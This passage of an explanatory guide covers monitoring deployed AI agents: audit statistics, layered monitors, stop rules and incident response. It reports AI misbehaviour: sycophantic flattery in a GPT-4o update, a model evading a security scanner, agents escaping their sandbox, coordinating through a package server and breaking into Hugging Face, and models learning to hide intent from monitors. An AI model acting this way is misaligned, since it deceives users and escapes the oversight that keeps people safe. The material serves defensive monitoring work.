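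The false-alarm figures are optimistic for two reasons. First, they are calculated as if claims were independent, but Pan and colleagues note that counts from the field often vary more than independence would imply and tend to cluster. One strict auditor on the Monday shift would be enough to cause this. Second, the figures are only correct if the baseline is right. If the true average was 11.4 when the insurer thought it was 10, the chart with an alarm level of 16 gives a false alarm roughly every six months instead of every 15 years.

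The outdated clause affects 200 claims a day, so it adds about 10 mistakes to each daily audit. The sum then grows by 7.5 a day, and the chart raises an alarm after about three days. By then the insurer has overpaid €150,000, compared with €1.5 million after a month without monitoring. If the insurer reserved 50 of the 500 audits for approved water-damage claims, the auditors would find mistakes in all 50 on the first day. They could then use the clause versions in the traces to find the cause.

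No choice of alarm level makes this audit suitable for very rare events, because it covers only 5% of the claims.

### Getting more from a small audit

Many companies can't pay for 500 audits a day. With 50 a day, the insurer takes ten times as long to collect the same evidence, so detection takes about 70 days and 7,000 extra claims go wrong.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, stretch the audits by adding labels from a second model. Suppose an AI judge reads every claim and marks the ones it thinks are wrong, while people audit a random sample. In its simplest form, the estimated error rate is

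$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \tilde{\ell}_j + \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \tilde{\ell}_i\right),$$

where $\tilde{\ell}$ is 1 if the judge marks a claim as wrong, $\ell$ is 1 if the auditors do, $N$ is the number of unaudited claims and $n$ the number of audited ones. The term in brackets corrects the judge's bias.

Suppose the judge flags 4.0% of the 9,500 unaudited claims. Among the 500 audited claims, it flags 18 (3.6%), while the auditors flag 15 (3.0%). The judge's rate is 0.6 percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate is $4.0 - 0.6 = 3.4\%$. If the judge and the auditors disagree on only five of the 500 claims, this estimate is about as precise as an audit of 1,200 claims. The more often they disagree, the less auditing the judge saves.

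The alarm goes off when a cautious lower estimate of the error rate exceeds a cautious upper estimate of the baseline plus a tolerance. Zhang and colleagues prove that the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a level the operator chooses, however poor the judge is. This guarantee requires auditing a random sample of current traffic. Methods that use no true labels can offer such a guarantee only under assumptions about the model that are hard to verify.

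The method is slow to detect a decline in a system that has run well for a long time, because it tracks the average error rate since monitoring began. If the error rate is 2% for 100 days and then rises to 3%, the average takes more than another 100 days to exceed 2.5%. An operator who sets a tolerance of half a percentage point would have to restart the monitoring regularly, or use the corrected estimates in a cumulative sum chart and give up the proof.

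### Three bugs that degraded Claude

In August 2025, three infrastructure faults began to degrade the answers of Anthropic's Claude models. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which Anthropic published that September, describes how the company's benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics and small trial releases all failed to detect the problem.

The first fault appeared on 5 August and sent 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company distributed traffic increased the number of misdirected requests, which reached 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour on 31 August. A second fault, which began on 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third exposed an old defect in a compiler, the software that prepares a program for a particular chip. The defect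 sometimes removed the most probable next word from consideration, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

Users noticed the loss of performance before it appeared in the metrics. Complaints began in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish them from the usual level of complaints and did not open an investigation until late in the month. It began releasing a fix for the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began. On 12 September its public incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), reported that the company had found the causes, and by 16 September the routing fix had reached all of the company's own platforms.

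The evaluations missed the damage partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Averaging probably hid some of it too. Suppose 5% of answers are bad on the normal servers and 50% on the wrong ones. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, the overall rate rises only from 5.0% to 5.4%, which few evaluations could distinguish from noise. Comparing the two groups of servers would show a tenfold difference, provided that each request's record includes the server that answered it. Users felt the difference because the routing was "sticky", meaning that someone who reached a wrong server was likely to be sent there again.

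Anthropic responded with evaluations that are more sensitive to broken implementations, tests for unexpected characters, and a plan to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. Seven months later it had to explain another decline, in its coding tool. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company had lowered the default reasoning effort in March 2026. A bug later that month made the tool discard its earlier reasoning on every turn of some sessions, and an instruction added in April to keep answers short made its code worse. Users again reported the problems, which neither staff use nor evaluations reproduced at first. The tests Anthropic chose before release had not detected the loss caused by the instruction, but when it later ran a broader set of evaluations, one showed a 3% drop.

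### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

OpenAI's problem in April 2025 was different because the measures it watched moved in the wrong direction. On 24 and 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts.

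OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the tests before release had looked good. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and the company had no release test for it. OpenAI released the version because the quantitative results were good. By Sunday 27 April, after two days of watching early use and feedback, it could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began a full rollback the next day.

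The training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes weakened the main reward that had held sycophancy in check. The trial then used the same kind of ratings to judge the result. A model that learns to please users will get good ratings from them, so the trial could hardly have exposed the problem. The insurer would make a similar mistake if it judged its assistant by customer satisfaction, because customers who are overpaid by €250 are likely to be satisfied.

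Detection after release took only about two days and depended on people reading what users wrote. OpenAI has since said it will let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good.

### Chest X-rays during COVID-19

Kore and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which the inputs clearly changed but the measured performance did not. They used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada, and a model that scores each image for 14 findings, such as pneumonia. Their main performance measure was the AUROC, the probability that the model scores a random image with a finding higher than a random image without it.

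When COVID-19 arrived in March 2020, the AUROC hardly changed. A drift test that compared images and model outputs with those of earlier months detected the first wave and its end, though with a delay. The stable AUROC does not prove that the model was safe to use. COVID-19 was not among the 14 findings, so the AUROC could not reflect a failure to recognise it. The labels came from software that extracted them from radiologists' reports, and such software can become less accurate when the patients change.

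The drift test also had weaknesses. In simulated changes, it detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 but needed a 30% increase to detect a change in patients over 65, and Kore and colleagues could not explain the difference. With samples of 500 images, it never detected a significant change in the share of men, however large the simulated change was. With 4,000 images, which a small clinic might take months to collect, it still needed a 40% increase. Scores for individual findings changed more than the averages did but were also much noisier.

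The study has since become a standard reference, and newer work tests how useful such an alarm is. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, altered the internal activations of two X-ray models in a way that mathematically could not affect their outputs. A monitor on the activations raised an alarm in all six of these tests, and a monitor on the outputs raised none. When they changed the images themselves in 30 ways, such as blurring or darkening them, the activation monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. The size of the activation change predicted the increase in error no better than guessing the average increase. The shift in the models' average output probabilities predicted it best.

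That ranking changed when the researchers measured harm in other ways, and both models had fallen short of the quality standard the researchers set in advance, so it would be rash to apply the ranking to insurance claims. The distinction between detectable and harmful change is better supported, because the six tests were designed to separate the two. When the insurer's claim mix shifts and the index jumps, the sensible response is to audit more claims of the kind that increased and keep the assistant running during the audit.

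## Detecting rare harmful actions

An audit of 500 claims a day can reveal a rise in ordinary mistakes, but it will almost never include a rare harmful action. Suppose the software company that supplies the claims assistant also serves other insurers and banks, and its agents complete 1,000,000 runs a day. A run is everything an agent does on one task, from the request to the final result. In ten of these daily runs, the agent does serious harm, such as paying a stranger or deleting a customer's records. A random audit of 500 runs a day would include one of them about every 200 days.

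Averages don't help either, because if the number of harmful runs doubled overnight, the share of runs without serious harm would fall only from 99.999% to 99.998%. As Pan and colleagues point out, average accuracy measures what a system can do, not whether it acts dependably and without unacceptable side effects. The company needs to monitor every run, and it has to use a program because nobody can read a million runs a day.

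### Base rates and a second stage

Suppose the monitor has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. Each day it flags 9 of the 10 harmful runs and about 1,000 of the 999,990 harmless ones. If $\pi$ is the share of runs that are harmful, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false positive rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f} = \frac{0.00001 \times 0.9}{0.00001 \times 0.9 + 0.99999 \times 0.001} \approx 0.9\%.$$

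People would have to read about 112 alerts to find one harmful run. At ten minutes each, a day's alerts would take 168 hours to read, or full-time work for 21 people. Better recall would hardly improve precision, since a monitor that caught all ten harmful runs would still have a precision of only 1%. A false positive rate ten times lower would raise precision to about 8%.

The company can add a second monitor that reads only the flagged runs. It has about 1,000 runs to read instead of a million, so it can be much slower and more thorough. With a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, it flags about 8 harmful runs and 10 harmless ones. People can read these 18 alerts in three hours, and nearly half are real. But the recall of the whole system is $0.9 \times 0.9 = 81\%$, so it misses about two harmful runs a day instead of one.

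These rates are assumptions, and recall is especially hard to establish. In AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the testers generated them.

### Shared blind spots

Multiplying two monitors' error rates gives the rate at which both fail only if their errors are independent. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, so their error rates can't simply be multiplied. The harm from such shared failures depends on how the company connects its monitors.

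The main danger in the two-stage system is that both stages raise the same false alarms. Some insurers pay repair firms directly, which can look like paying a stranger. If the second monitor flags these payments for the same reason as the first, it might clear only 80% of the false alarms instead of 99%. People would then receive 200 false alerts a day along with the 8 real ones, and precision would drop from 45% to about 4%.

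Shared misses don't reduce recall any further in this arrangement, because the first stage has already discarded the runs that both monitors would miss. They matter when the company has two monitors read every run and lets either one raise an alert, hoping each will catch what the other misses. Suppose the first monitor misses 10% of harmful runs. The table compares possible second monitors over 30 days with 300 harmful runs.

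| Second monitor | Share it misses by itself | Share it misses of the first monitor's misses | Harmful runs that escape both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | | 30 |
| Same model family | 10% | 80% | 24 |
| Different model family | 20% | 30% | 9 |
| Fully independent | 10% | 10% | 3 |

The model from a different family is the worse monitor by itself but much the better partner. (The extra false alarms from a second monitor are the price of this arrangement, and a later stage has to remove them.)

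The quality of the reviewing model still matters. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI used its own models to look for misbehaviour in real ChatGPT conversations. GPT-5 was better than the older o3, and o3 was better than the still older o1, at finding real problems without false alarms and at rating their severity from 0 to 7. If a company's strongest available reviewer belongs to the same family as its agents, replacing it with a much weaker model from another family could do more harm than good. Using another provider's model also means sending that provider the customers' data.

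It may be easier to give the second monitor different evidence. A probe on the model's activations, a model that reads the reasoning, and a program that compares the payee's bank account with the policy are likely to make different mistakes, even if one company built all three.

Blind spots are most dangerous when an agent repeats the same harmful act. If the two-stage system missed a random 19% of harmful runs, the chance of it missing all five harmful runs by one agent would be $0.19^5$, or about 1 in 4,000. But if the missed 19% are kinds of harm that the system never detects, an agent that repeats the same act five times still has a 19% chance of escaping detection every time.

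### Judging the whole run

Checking each action separately can miss harm that is visible only in the sequence. An agent might change the bank details on a customer's account, reopen an old claim and pay it. Claims staff do each of these things every day, but the three together should make a reviewer ask whether the customer requested any of them.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an incident during the company's limited internal use of a model it had trained for long tasks. The model got around a security scanner through a series of steps that each looked acceptable. It stated its purpose both in its comments to the user and in its reasoning. OpenAI paused access to the model, some of whose failures were of kinds that pre-deployment tests had not captured. Before restoring limited access, the company gave users more visibility and control and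 added monitoring of whole trajectories, or sequences of actions. A reviewer of a trajectory has to ask, in OpenAI's words, "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?"

Conversations can go wrong in the same way. In one of Sheahan's examples, an assistant ended almost every message for eight turns with the same question, which would have been harmless if asked once. In another, an assistant repeatedly promised to work in the background and deliver a result later, and the user waited for hours before it said it could not. Any one of these promises could pass for ordinary politeness, but the reviewing model detected that the assistant's statements contradicted each other over time.

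Agents can also delegate parts of a task to other agents. Pan and colleagues report that in some hierarchies, longer chains of delegation led to more unauthorised actions, even as the agents completed more of their tasks. A monitor therefore has to trace every subordinate agent's work, which is possible only if each span records its parent span.

Judging steps separately also multiplies false alarms. Suppose a run has 200 steps, and a monitor with a false positive rate of 0.1% judges each one independently. The chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless run is

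$$1 - 0.999^{200} \approx 18\%,$$

so the monitor would flag about 180,000 harmless runs a day. To bring that back down to 1,000, it would need a false positive rate of 0.0005% per step, and a threshold that strict would cost it some recall.

Rereading a whole run after every step takes a lot of computation. If a run has 200 steps and each adds 500 fragments of text, the complete run has 100,000 fragments. A monitor that rereads the full history after every step processes about 10 million, 100 times as many as one that reads the run once at the end. The company could have the monitor read the whole history before any irreversible step, such as a payment, and again at the end.

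### OpenAI's layered system

*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes the fairly simple system that OpenAI was using to monitor its internal coding agents in March 2026. After each session, the model GPT-5.4 Thinking checked the agent's tool use and reasoning for conduct that conflicted with the user's intent or company rules, and sent suspicious cases to people.

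OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes a system with four automated layers before the human response. Layer 0 consists of probes on the model's activations, layer 1 is a reviewing model, layer 2 is an investigative agent, and layer 3 is an automated investigation. The system is meant to let responders intervene before an incident escalates.

The claims software company could copy this order. The tasks and rates in the next table are illustrative and not OpenAI's.

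| Layer | Task at the claims company | Recall | False positive rate | Harmful runs left | Harmless runs left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0. Probes | Score every run for signs of deception | 99% | 5% | 9.9 | 50,000 |
| 1. Reviewing model | Read the flagged runs in full | 95% | 1% | 9.4 | 500 |
| 2. Investigative agent | Check whether the customer asked for the new bank details | 97% | 5% | 9.1 | 25 |
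| 3. Automated investigation | Search other runs for payments to the same account | 98% | 40% | 8.9 | 10 |

People again read about 19 alerts a day, but the system now catches nearly 9 of the 10 harmful runs instead of 8. It catches more because the probes in the first layer are set to flag any run that looks even slightly suspicious. This produces 50,000 false alarms, but later layers can't recover a harmful run that the probes miss. The table assumes that each layer makes mistakes independently, which is less likely to hold for four layers than for two.

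Running the probes before the model also keeps computing costs down. Suppose the company's agents cost €100,000 a day to run, and a model can read each run for a fifth of the run's cost. Having it read every run would add €20,000 a day. If probes select 5% of the runs for it to read, that falls to about €1,000 a day, and the probes cost almost nothing.

OpenAI's actual overhead was about 20% in August 2026, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). The figure is for a new system that monitors the company's riskiest work, and it is a percentage of the computing cost of that work alone. OpenAI said it would not bill customers for the overhead. The figure is two months older than the October design and doesn't show how the cost divides among the layers. Even so, an operator planning to monitor agents closely should probably budget for monitoring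 to add substantially to the agents' running costs, and treat €1,000 on top of €100,000 as an optimistic estimate.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists monitoring as one of several protections, alongside training the model to behave well, sandboxes (isolated environments that limit what an agent can reach) and safeguards that block actions. OpenAI relies on sandboxes to contain its models during research. When staff start to use a model internally, OpenAI shifts its emphasis to testing the model's alignment and watching its behaviour closely.

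### Before the action or after it

A monitor can check an action before allowing it, or review the run afterwards. Taylor and colleagues describe blocking actions before they cause harm as a core approach to overseeing agents. If an agent is about to pay a stranger, the monitor can block the payment, whereas the money may already be gone if the run is reviewed an hour later.

The same difference appeared on a larger scale in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of the models' hacking abilities. According to OpenAI's technical report, the models compromised parts of those systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity six days later, on 19 July.

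In an AISI cybersecurity test, agents took sustained action against real people. AISI paused its highest-risk tests and, as its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains, introduced real-time monitoring of test runs, tightened controls on internet access and re-examined how it designs the tests.

Blocking has disadvantages that reviewing afterwards does not. A two-second check on each step adds nearly seven minutes to a run of 200 steps. Every false alarm interrupts legitimate work, so customers may not accept a false positive rate that would only annoy a reviewer. There is also less evidence to use, because the agent's later actions have not happened yet. In one of Sheahan's cases, a user made an ambiguous request and an assistant wrote a spreadsheet macro that deleted entire rows. The mistake became apparent only when the user ran the macro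 and complained about the lost data.

A block also tells the agent that its attempt failed, and a persistent agent may try again. If a monitor stops 90% of harmful attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%.$$

The chance is 10% if the system ends the run at the first block and 19% if it ends the run at the second. OpenAI warned after its scanner incident that a model working over long periods can learn what an approval system fails to catch. A monitor should therefore count the blocked attempts in each run and raise an alert when there are several.

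Using both makes sense for most companies. The claims company could hold payments, deletions and messages to customers until they pass a check, which might affect three steps in a run and add six seconds. It can then review the complete run with a slower, stronger monitor. Goodfire suggests a middle course for probes, which are fast enough to pause a run in progress.

### All traffic or a sample

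Sampling has the same weakness here as in storing traces. If the monitor read only 1% of the company's runs, it would flag a harmful one about every eleven days and leave roughly 110 other harmful runs unexamined in that time.

A full review can be enormous. Goodfire mentions an Anthropic investigation of cybersecurity incidents that involved 481 million transcripts, and argues that having a second model judge everything is slow and prohibitively expensive. But OpenAI's 20% suggests that a well-funded developer can afford extensive monitoring where the risk is highest. For other developers, the best compromise seems to be to run probes on all traffic and have a second model review a small part of it.

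A company can also sample the conversations that are most likely to contain violations. Sheahan had models look for conversations in which the user's mood got worse, and these were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for its models. This is useful for a problem that occurs in 2% of conversations, because it might then occur in 4% of the sample. But for a harm that occurs in one run in 100,000, reviewers would still have to read about 50,000 runs to find each case. The method also wouldn't help with an agent that works without talking to anyone.

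"All traffic" has to include test and research systems, because a monitor has zero recall on runs it never receives. The models that broke into Hugging Face were running in a test environment without the automatic review that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI had turned off certain safeguards to measure what the models could do.

### Fixed rules or a model's judgement

The claims company could use a rule that prevents agents from paying any account added to the policy after the date of the claim. Such a rule is fast and gives the same answer every time, and an auditor can read it. The agent's reasoning cannot change the result. But the rule also blocks payments to honest customers who have just changed banks, and it doesn't protect against harms that its author did not foresee.

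Pan and colleagues recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, and restricting its access as if it were an untrusted account. The specification covers the tools and targets the agent may use, actions it must never take, when it should stop or ask for help, and what a person has to confirm. They want the company to enforce these rules through permissions and independent checks that the agent cannot waive. Written instructions alone would leave the agent to decide whether to follow them.

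A reviewing model can detect problems that nobody listed in advance. Sheahan's models were not given a list of faults to expect, yet they identified known differences between versions of ChatGPT, such as the cooler tone of GPT-5 compared with GPT-4o. They also found faults that users apparently had not noticed. However, such judgements can vary with the wording of a run and are harder to verify afterwards. AISI wants monitoring to detect honest mistakes and unapproved strategies as well as unauthorised actions, but a list of forbidden actions covers only unauthorised actions well.

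So the company should use rules wherever it can state exactly what must not happen, especially for actions it cannot reverse. It can then use the reviewing model mainly to look for sequences of actions that break no rule but still look wrong.

### The risk of training against the monitor

Lowering a model's reward in training whenever a monitor raises an alarm risks teaching the model to hide its misbehaviour, even if the monitor is good. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports this problem with penalties on written reasoning, which left most of the misbehaviour in place and taught the models to hide their intent.

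Suppose that 100 runs in a training set are harmful and the monitor flags 90 of them. After training against the monitor, the same tasks might produce these results:

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful runs | 100 | 60 |
| Harmful runs that the monitor flags | 90 | 5 |
| Harmful runs that it misses | 10 | 55 |
| Recall | 90% | 8% |

Alerts have fallen by 94% but harm has fallen by only 40%, and the number of harmful runs that the monitor misses has more than quintupled. Anyone who watched only the alerts would wrongly conclude that the training had nearly solved the problem. The monitor will also be much less useful after release, because the model has learned to avoid the signs that the monitor detects.

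OpenAI's October design includes monitoring agents without giving them an incentive to obscure their behaviour or evade the monitor. The basic precaution is to keep the monitor's verdicts out of the reward. Sheahan likewise uses changes in users' mood only to find conversations worth examining, never as a training target. Goodfire proposes using alarms to find the broken or impossible tasks that encourage cheating, so that developers can repair them before training continues. This removes a cause of misbehaviour without rewarding a model for appearing to behave well, but it doesn't help when a model misbehaves on a sound task.

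Keeping monitoring completely separate from training is hard. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and internal use as a way to measure alignment, and a company will naturally want to release the model that scores best. Suppose one candidate does harm in 20 test runs and the monitor flags 18 of them, while another does harm in 40 and the monitor flags 12. A company that picks the candidate with fewer alerts chooses the more harmful model, even though no alert affected a reward. OpenAI also used what it learned from its long-horizon model's failures to improve later training, as any responsible developer would, but this may also create some pressure on models to avoid detection.

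Customers who never train a model can create the same pressure. If the insurer's staff keep rewriting the assistant's instructions until the alerts stop, they may end up with wording that avoids alerts but still leads to wrong payments. They should keep at least one check out of this process, such as a monthly comparison of payees' bank accounts with the policies, and look at its results only after settling on the new instructions.

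## Acting on a warning in time

On the morning after the index rebuild, the insurer's version check can raise an alert on the first water-damage claim. Somebody then has to judge whether the alert is real and how serious it is (triage), decide to stop the payments, and stop them. The alert is useful only if

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{triage}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{contain}} < t_{\text{harm}},$$

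where the time to harm, $t_{\text{harm}}$, runs from the first detectable sign of a fault to damage that nobody can undo.

Suppose the assistant starts work at 8:00 and the insurer sends the day's payments to the bank in one batch at 16:00, so the time to harm is eight hours. If detection takes 5 minutes, triage 40, the decision 60 and containment 15, the insurer stops the batch with six hours to spare. If the insurer instead pays each claim as soon as the assistant approves it, the time to harm is a few minutes, and the same response is too slow for the first claims. The response still prevents later overpayments, but holding payments until the afternoon would protect the first claims too, with little downside.

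Average response times are a poor guide to whether a team will act in time. If each of the four steps finishes within its limit 90% of the time, and delays are independent, all four finish on time in only 66% of cases. The longest delay is often the wait for someone to arrive at work. A team that works 40 of the week's 168 hours is absent for 76% of alerts that come at random times, and an alert at 18:00 on Friday waits 63 hours until Monday at 9:00.

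### Knight Capital's unread e-mails

Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm, had 89 minutes of warning before a software fault began to flood the market with orders on 1 August 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets, described the cause in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight was installing new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the exchanges, but a technician missed one. That server still contained a function called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003 and accidentally broken in 2005. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

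From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. After the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server kept sending orders without counting the shares it had already traded, and turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million.

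Senior staff saw large positions building up in one account as soon as the market opened. The account had a limit of $2 million, but their screen didn't display it and no software enforced it. By the end, the unwanted positions totaled about $6.65 billion. If they grew at a steady rate, the account passed its limit within the first second. People could have prevented the loss in the 89 minutes before the market opened, but after that only an automatic stop could have enforced the limit.

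Knight also had no procedures to guide staff through an incident. Staff searched for the cause while the system stayed connected to the market. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. The SEC concluded that technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Knight paid $12 million to settle, without admitting or denying the findings, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

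### Severity levels and named responders

Knight sent its messages to a group, so no particular person had to answer them. An operator can avoid this by sorting alerts into levels and assigning each level a responder, a time limit and a first action. The insurer might use these:

| Level | Example | Responder | Time limit | First action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The mix of claims shifts | Data analyst | Five working days | Audit more claims of the kind that increased |
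| 2 | The cumulative sum chart raises an alarm | Head of home claims | One working day | Compare traces from before and after the rise |
| 3 | The lookup returns a clause that is no longer in force | Engineer on call | 30 minutes | Hold the affected payments |
| 4 | The assistant tries to pay an account that no customer supplied | Software, then the engineer on call | Seconds | Block the payment and end the run |

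A warning's level should depend on how bad the harm could be and how soon it could happen. A 20% chance that an agent is paying strangers is more urgent than a certainty that forms have become longer. Each responder needs a deputy, and both need the authority to stop the system without asking anyone. If they have to reach a manager first, the manager's response time is part of $t_{\text{decide}}$.

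Someone also has to decide when the system may restart, preferably not the person whose targets suffer while it is down.

### Stop rules and false stops

A stop rule specifies in advance which evidence triggers which kind of stop. Without one, the responder has to weigh an unclear signal against the certain annoyance of interrupting other people's work. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI adopted a rule under which its safety, security and research teams are expected to pause an activity if they receive an urgent alert about it and can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

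OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag concerning activity. Together with the 30 minutes for triage, that allows up to an hour before a pause. Knight's losses built up in 45 minutes, so a system that can do harm that quickly needs an automatic stop. OpenAI is building software to end an evaluation if the people it alerts don't respond.

To weigh automatic stops against the cost of false ones, suppose an alert is real with probability $p$, a stop prevents a loss of $B$ if it is real, and the stop costs $C$ either way. Stopping is worthwhile on average if

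$$pB > C.$$

The insurer approves about 20 water-damage claims an hour over a ten-hour day. If it pays claims immediately and a person needs an hour to review an alert, an automatic stop prevents up to $20 \times €250 = €5{,}000$ in overpayments. Suppose an hour's delay costs €5 a claim in complaints and extra work. Holding only the 20 water-damage claims costs €100, which is worthwhile if at least 2% of alerts are real. Holding all 1,000 claims that arrive in that hour costs €5,000, which is worthwhile only if every alert is real.

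Narrow stops are also easier to cover by hand. If each claim takes ten minutes, four people can process 20 an hour, but 1,000 an hour would take 167 people. Systems that people depend on for heating or emergency calls can't simply stop, so they need a manual or simpler automatic fallback before anyone writes a stop rule.

When the possible harm is large, a stop can be justified even if the monitor raises many false alarms. The single monitor for the million daily agent runs had a precision of about 0.9%. If a stop costs €100, acting on this monitor's alerts saves money on average when a real case would cost more than about €11,000. A payment to a stranger or the loss of customer records could easily cost more than that.

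OpenAI uses automatic stops in a product for developers. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* explains that the monitor reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation, for example over a destructive change or a transfer of sensitive data. OpenAI warns that the monitor can miss problems and flag legitimate activity, and that a flag doesn't prove that anyone broke a rule. The review runs while the agent works, so the agent may finish a quick action before the stop takes effect.

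### Rolling back and keeping evidence

Stopping the system leaves the fault in place. A rollback returns the system to a version that worked, but Knight's staff made their problem worse by rolling back before they knew which version was at fault. The insurer could make the same mistake. Restoring the previous night's search index would put the new clause first again, but restoring the clause database from February would delete that clause and make every water-damage payment €250 too high.

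The engineer should therefore run the restored version on a few old claims with known answers before she lets it pay anyone. She should also delete the outdated clause, because the next rebuild could reverse the ranking again.

Before repairing anything, she should copy the traces, the faulty index, the clause table and the current settings to storage that the assistant can't access, and record a hash of each copy. She should also write down when each person saw the alert, what they decided and why, because investigators will ask about people's decisions as well as the software. Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI and that other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve internal documents.

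### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI had several chances to prevent its models from breaking into Hugging Face in July 2026. The models were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to exploit a given vulnerability in a program. Some of its tasks appear impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other.

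The agents were supposed to work in isolation, without direct internet access, but they could all download software packages from a shared internal server. During training in May, agents without the files they needed began to leave notes for each other on this server. They also found a way to reach the internet through it.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | OpenAI's response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Around 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | Work continues |
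| 27 June | A security tool detects a scan of the internal network | Responders trace it to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity makes the package server unavailable, and responders find that someone has gained administrator control of it | OpenAI takes the server offline, revokes the agents' credentials and blocks the flaw they used |
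| 7 July | | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again through the rebuilt server | None |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | None |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident | OpenAI contacts it as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | A security tool detects unusual activity linked to the package server | OpenAI begins to stop ExploitGym about five and a half hours later |
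| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its models may have been involved | It informs Hugging Face and starts wider containment |

By the end of the 27 June investigation, responders knew that agents were using the server to communicate and to move through the network. Detection and triage had worked, but on-call staff then made the wrong decision and let the test continue. OpenAI doesn't explain why. In a test of hacking skills, staff can easily dismiss a network scan as part of the agent's task. If the rule had been to stop any agent that left its assigned environment, whatever its task, staff could not have let the test continue for that reason.

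OpenAI's repair in early July was too narrow. It fixed the flaw that had given agents control of the server, but leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet understand why the message board mattered. The tests resumed, and within about a day agents had found another way out. Knight had made a similar mistake after losing nearly $7.5 million in 2011, when a system used test data for real trading. The SEC criticised it for fixing that problem without asking whether other systems could also send wrong orders.

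OpenAI had enough time to act before the harm occurred. The agents first received data from a Hugging Face server on 11 July, 46 days after they first reached the internet through the package server, 14 days after the June alert, and about 76 hours after they regained access on 8 July. A response as fast as the one on 19 July would have been in time if it had begun at any of those three earlier points.

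Once the agents could run commands on Hugging Face's servers, they needed less than 13 hours to gain administrative access across several of its computing clusters. They eventually ran code on 41 production workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Even the response on 19 July was too slow to protect OpenAI. Two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, agents read 956 secrets stored in the company's cloud systems, including credentials for the security tool's sensors. A pause after 30 minutes could have prevented this, but responders didn't know which work to pause until later, when they connected the alert to ExploitGym. OpenAI is now developing tools that let responders halt all evaluations of a given type at once.

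OpenAI also says its current monitoring of written reasoning would have caught the initial activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI published no recall or false positive rate to support the claim, and it improved its detection of such behaviour with hindsight. An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, and nobody acted on the June alert. The 30-minute rule is therefore at least as important as the better monitor.

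*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that many security experts think basic controls could have prevented many incidents of this kind. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that insufficient controls and unexpectedly fast progress in the models were both to blame. The dates in the table more strongly support insufficient controls as the cause, since people saw the agents escaping weeks before the breach.

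### What outside investigators could learn

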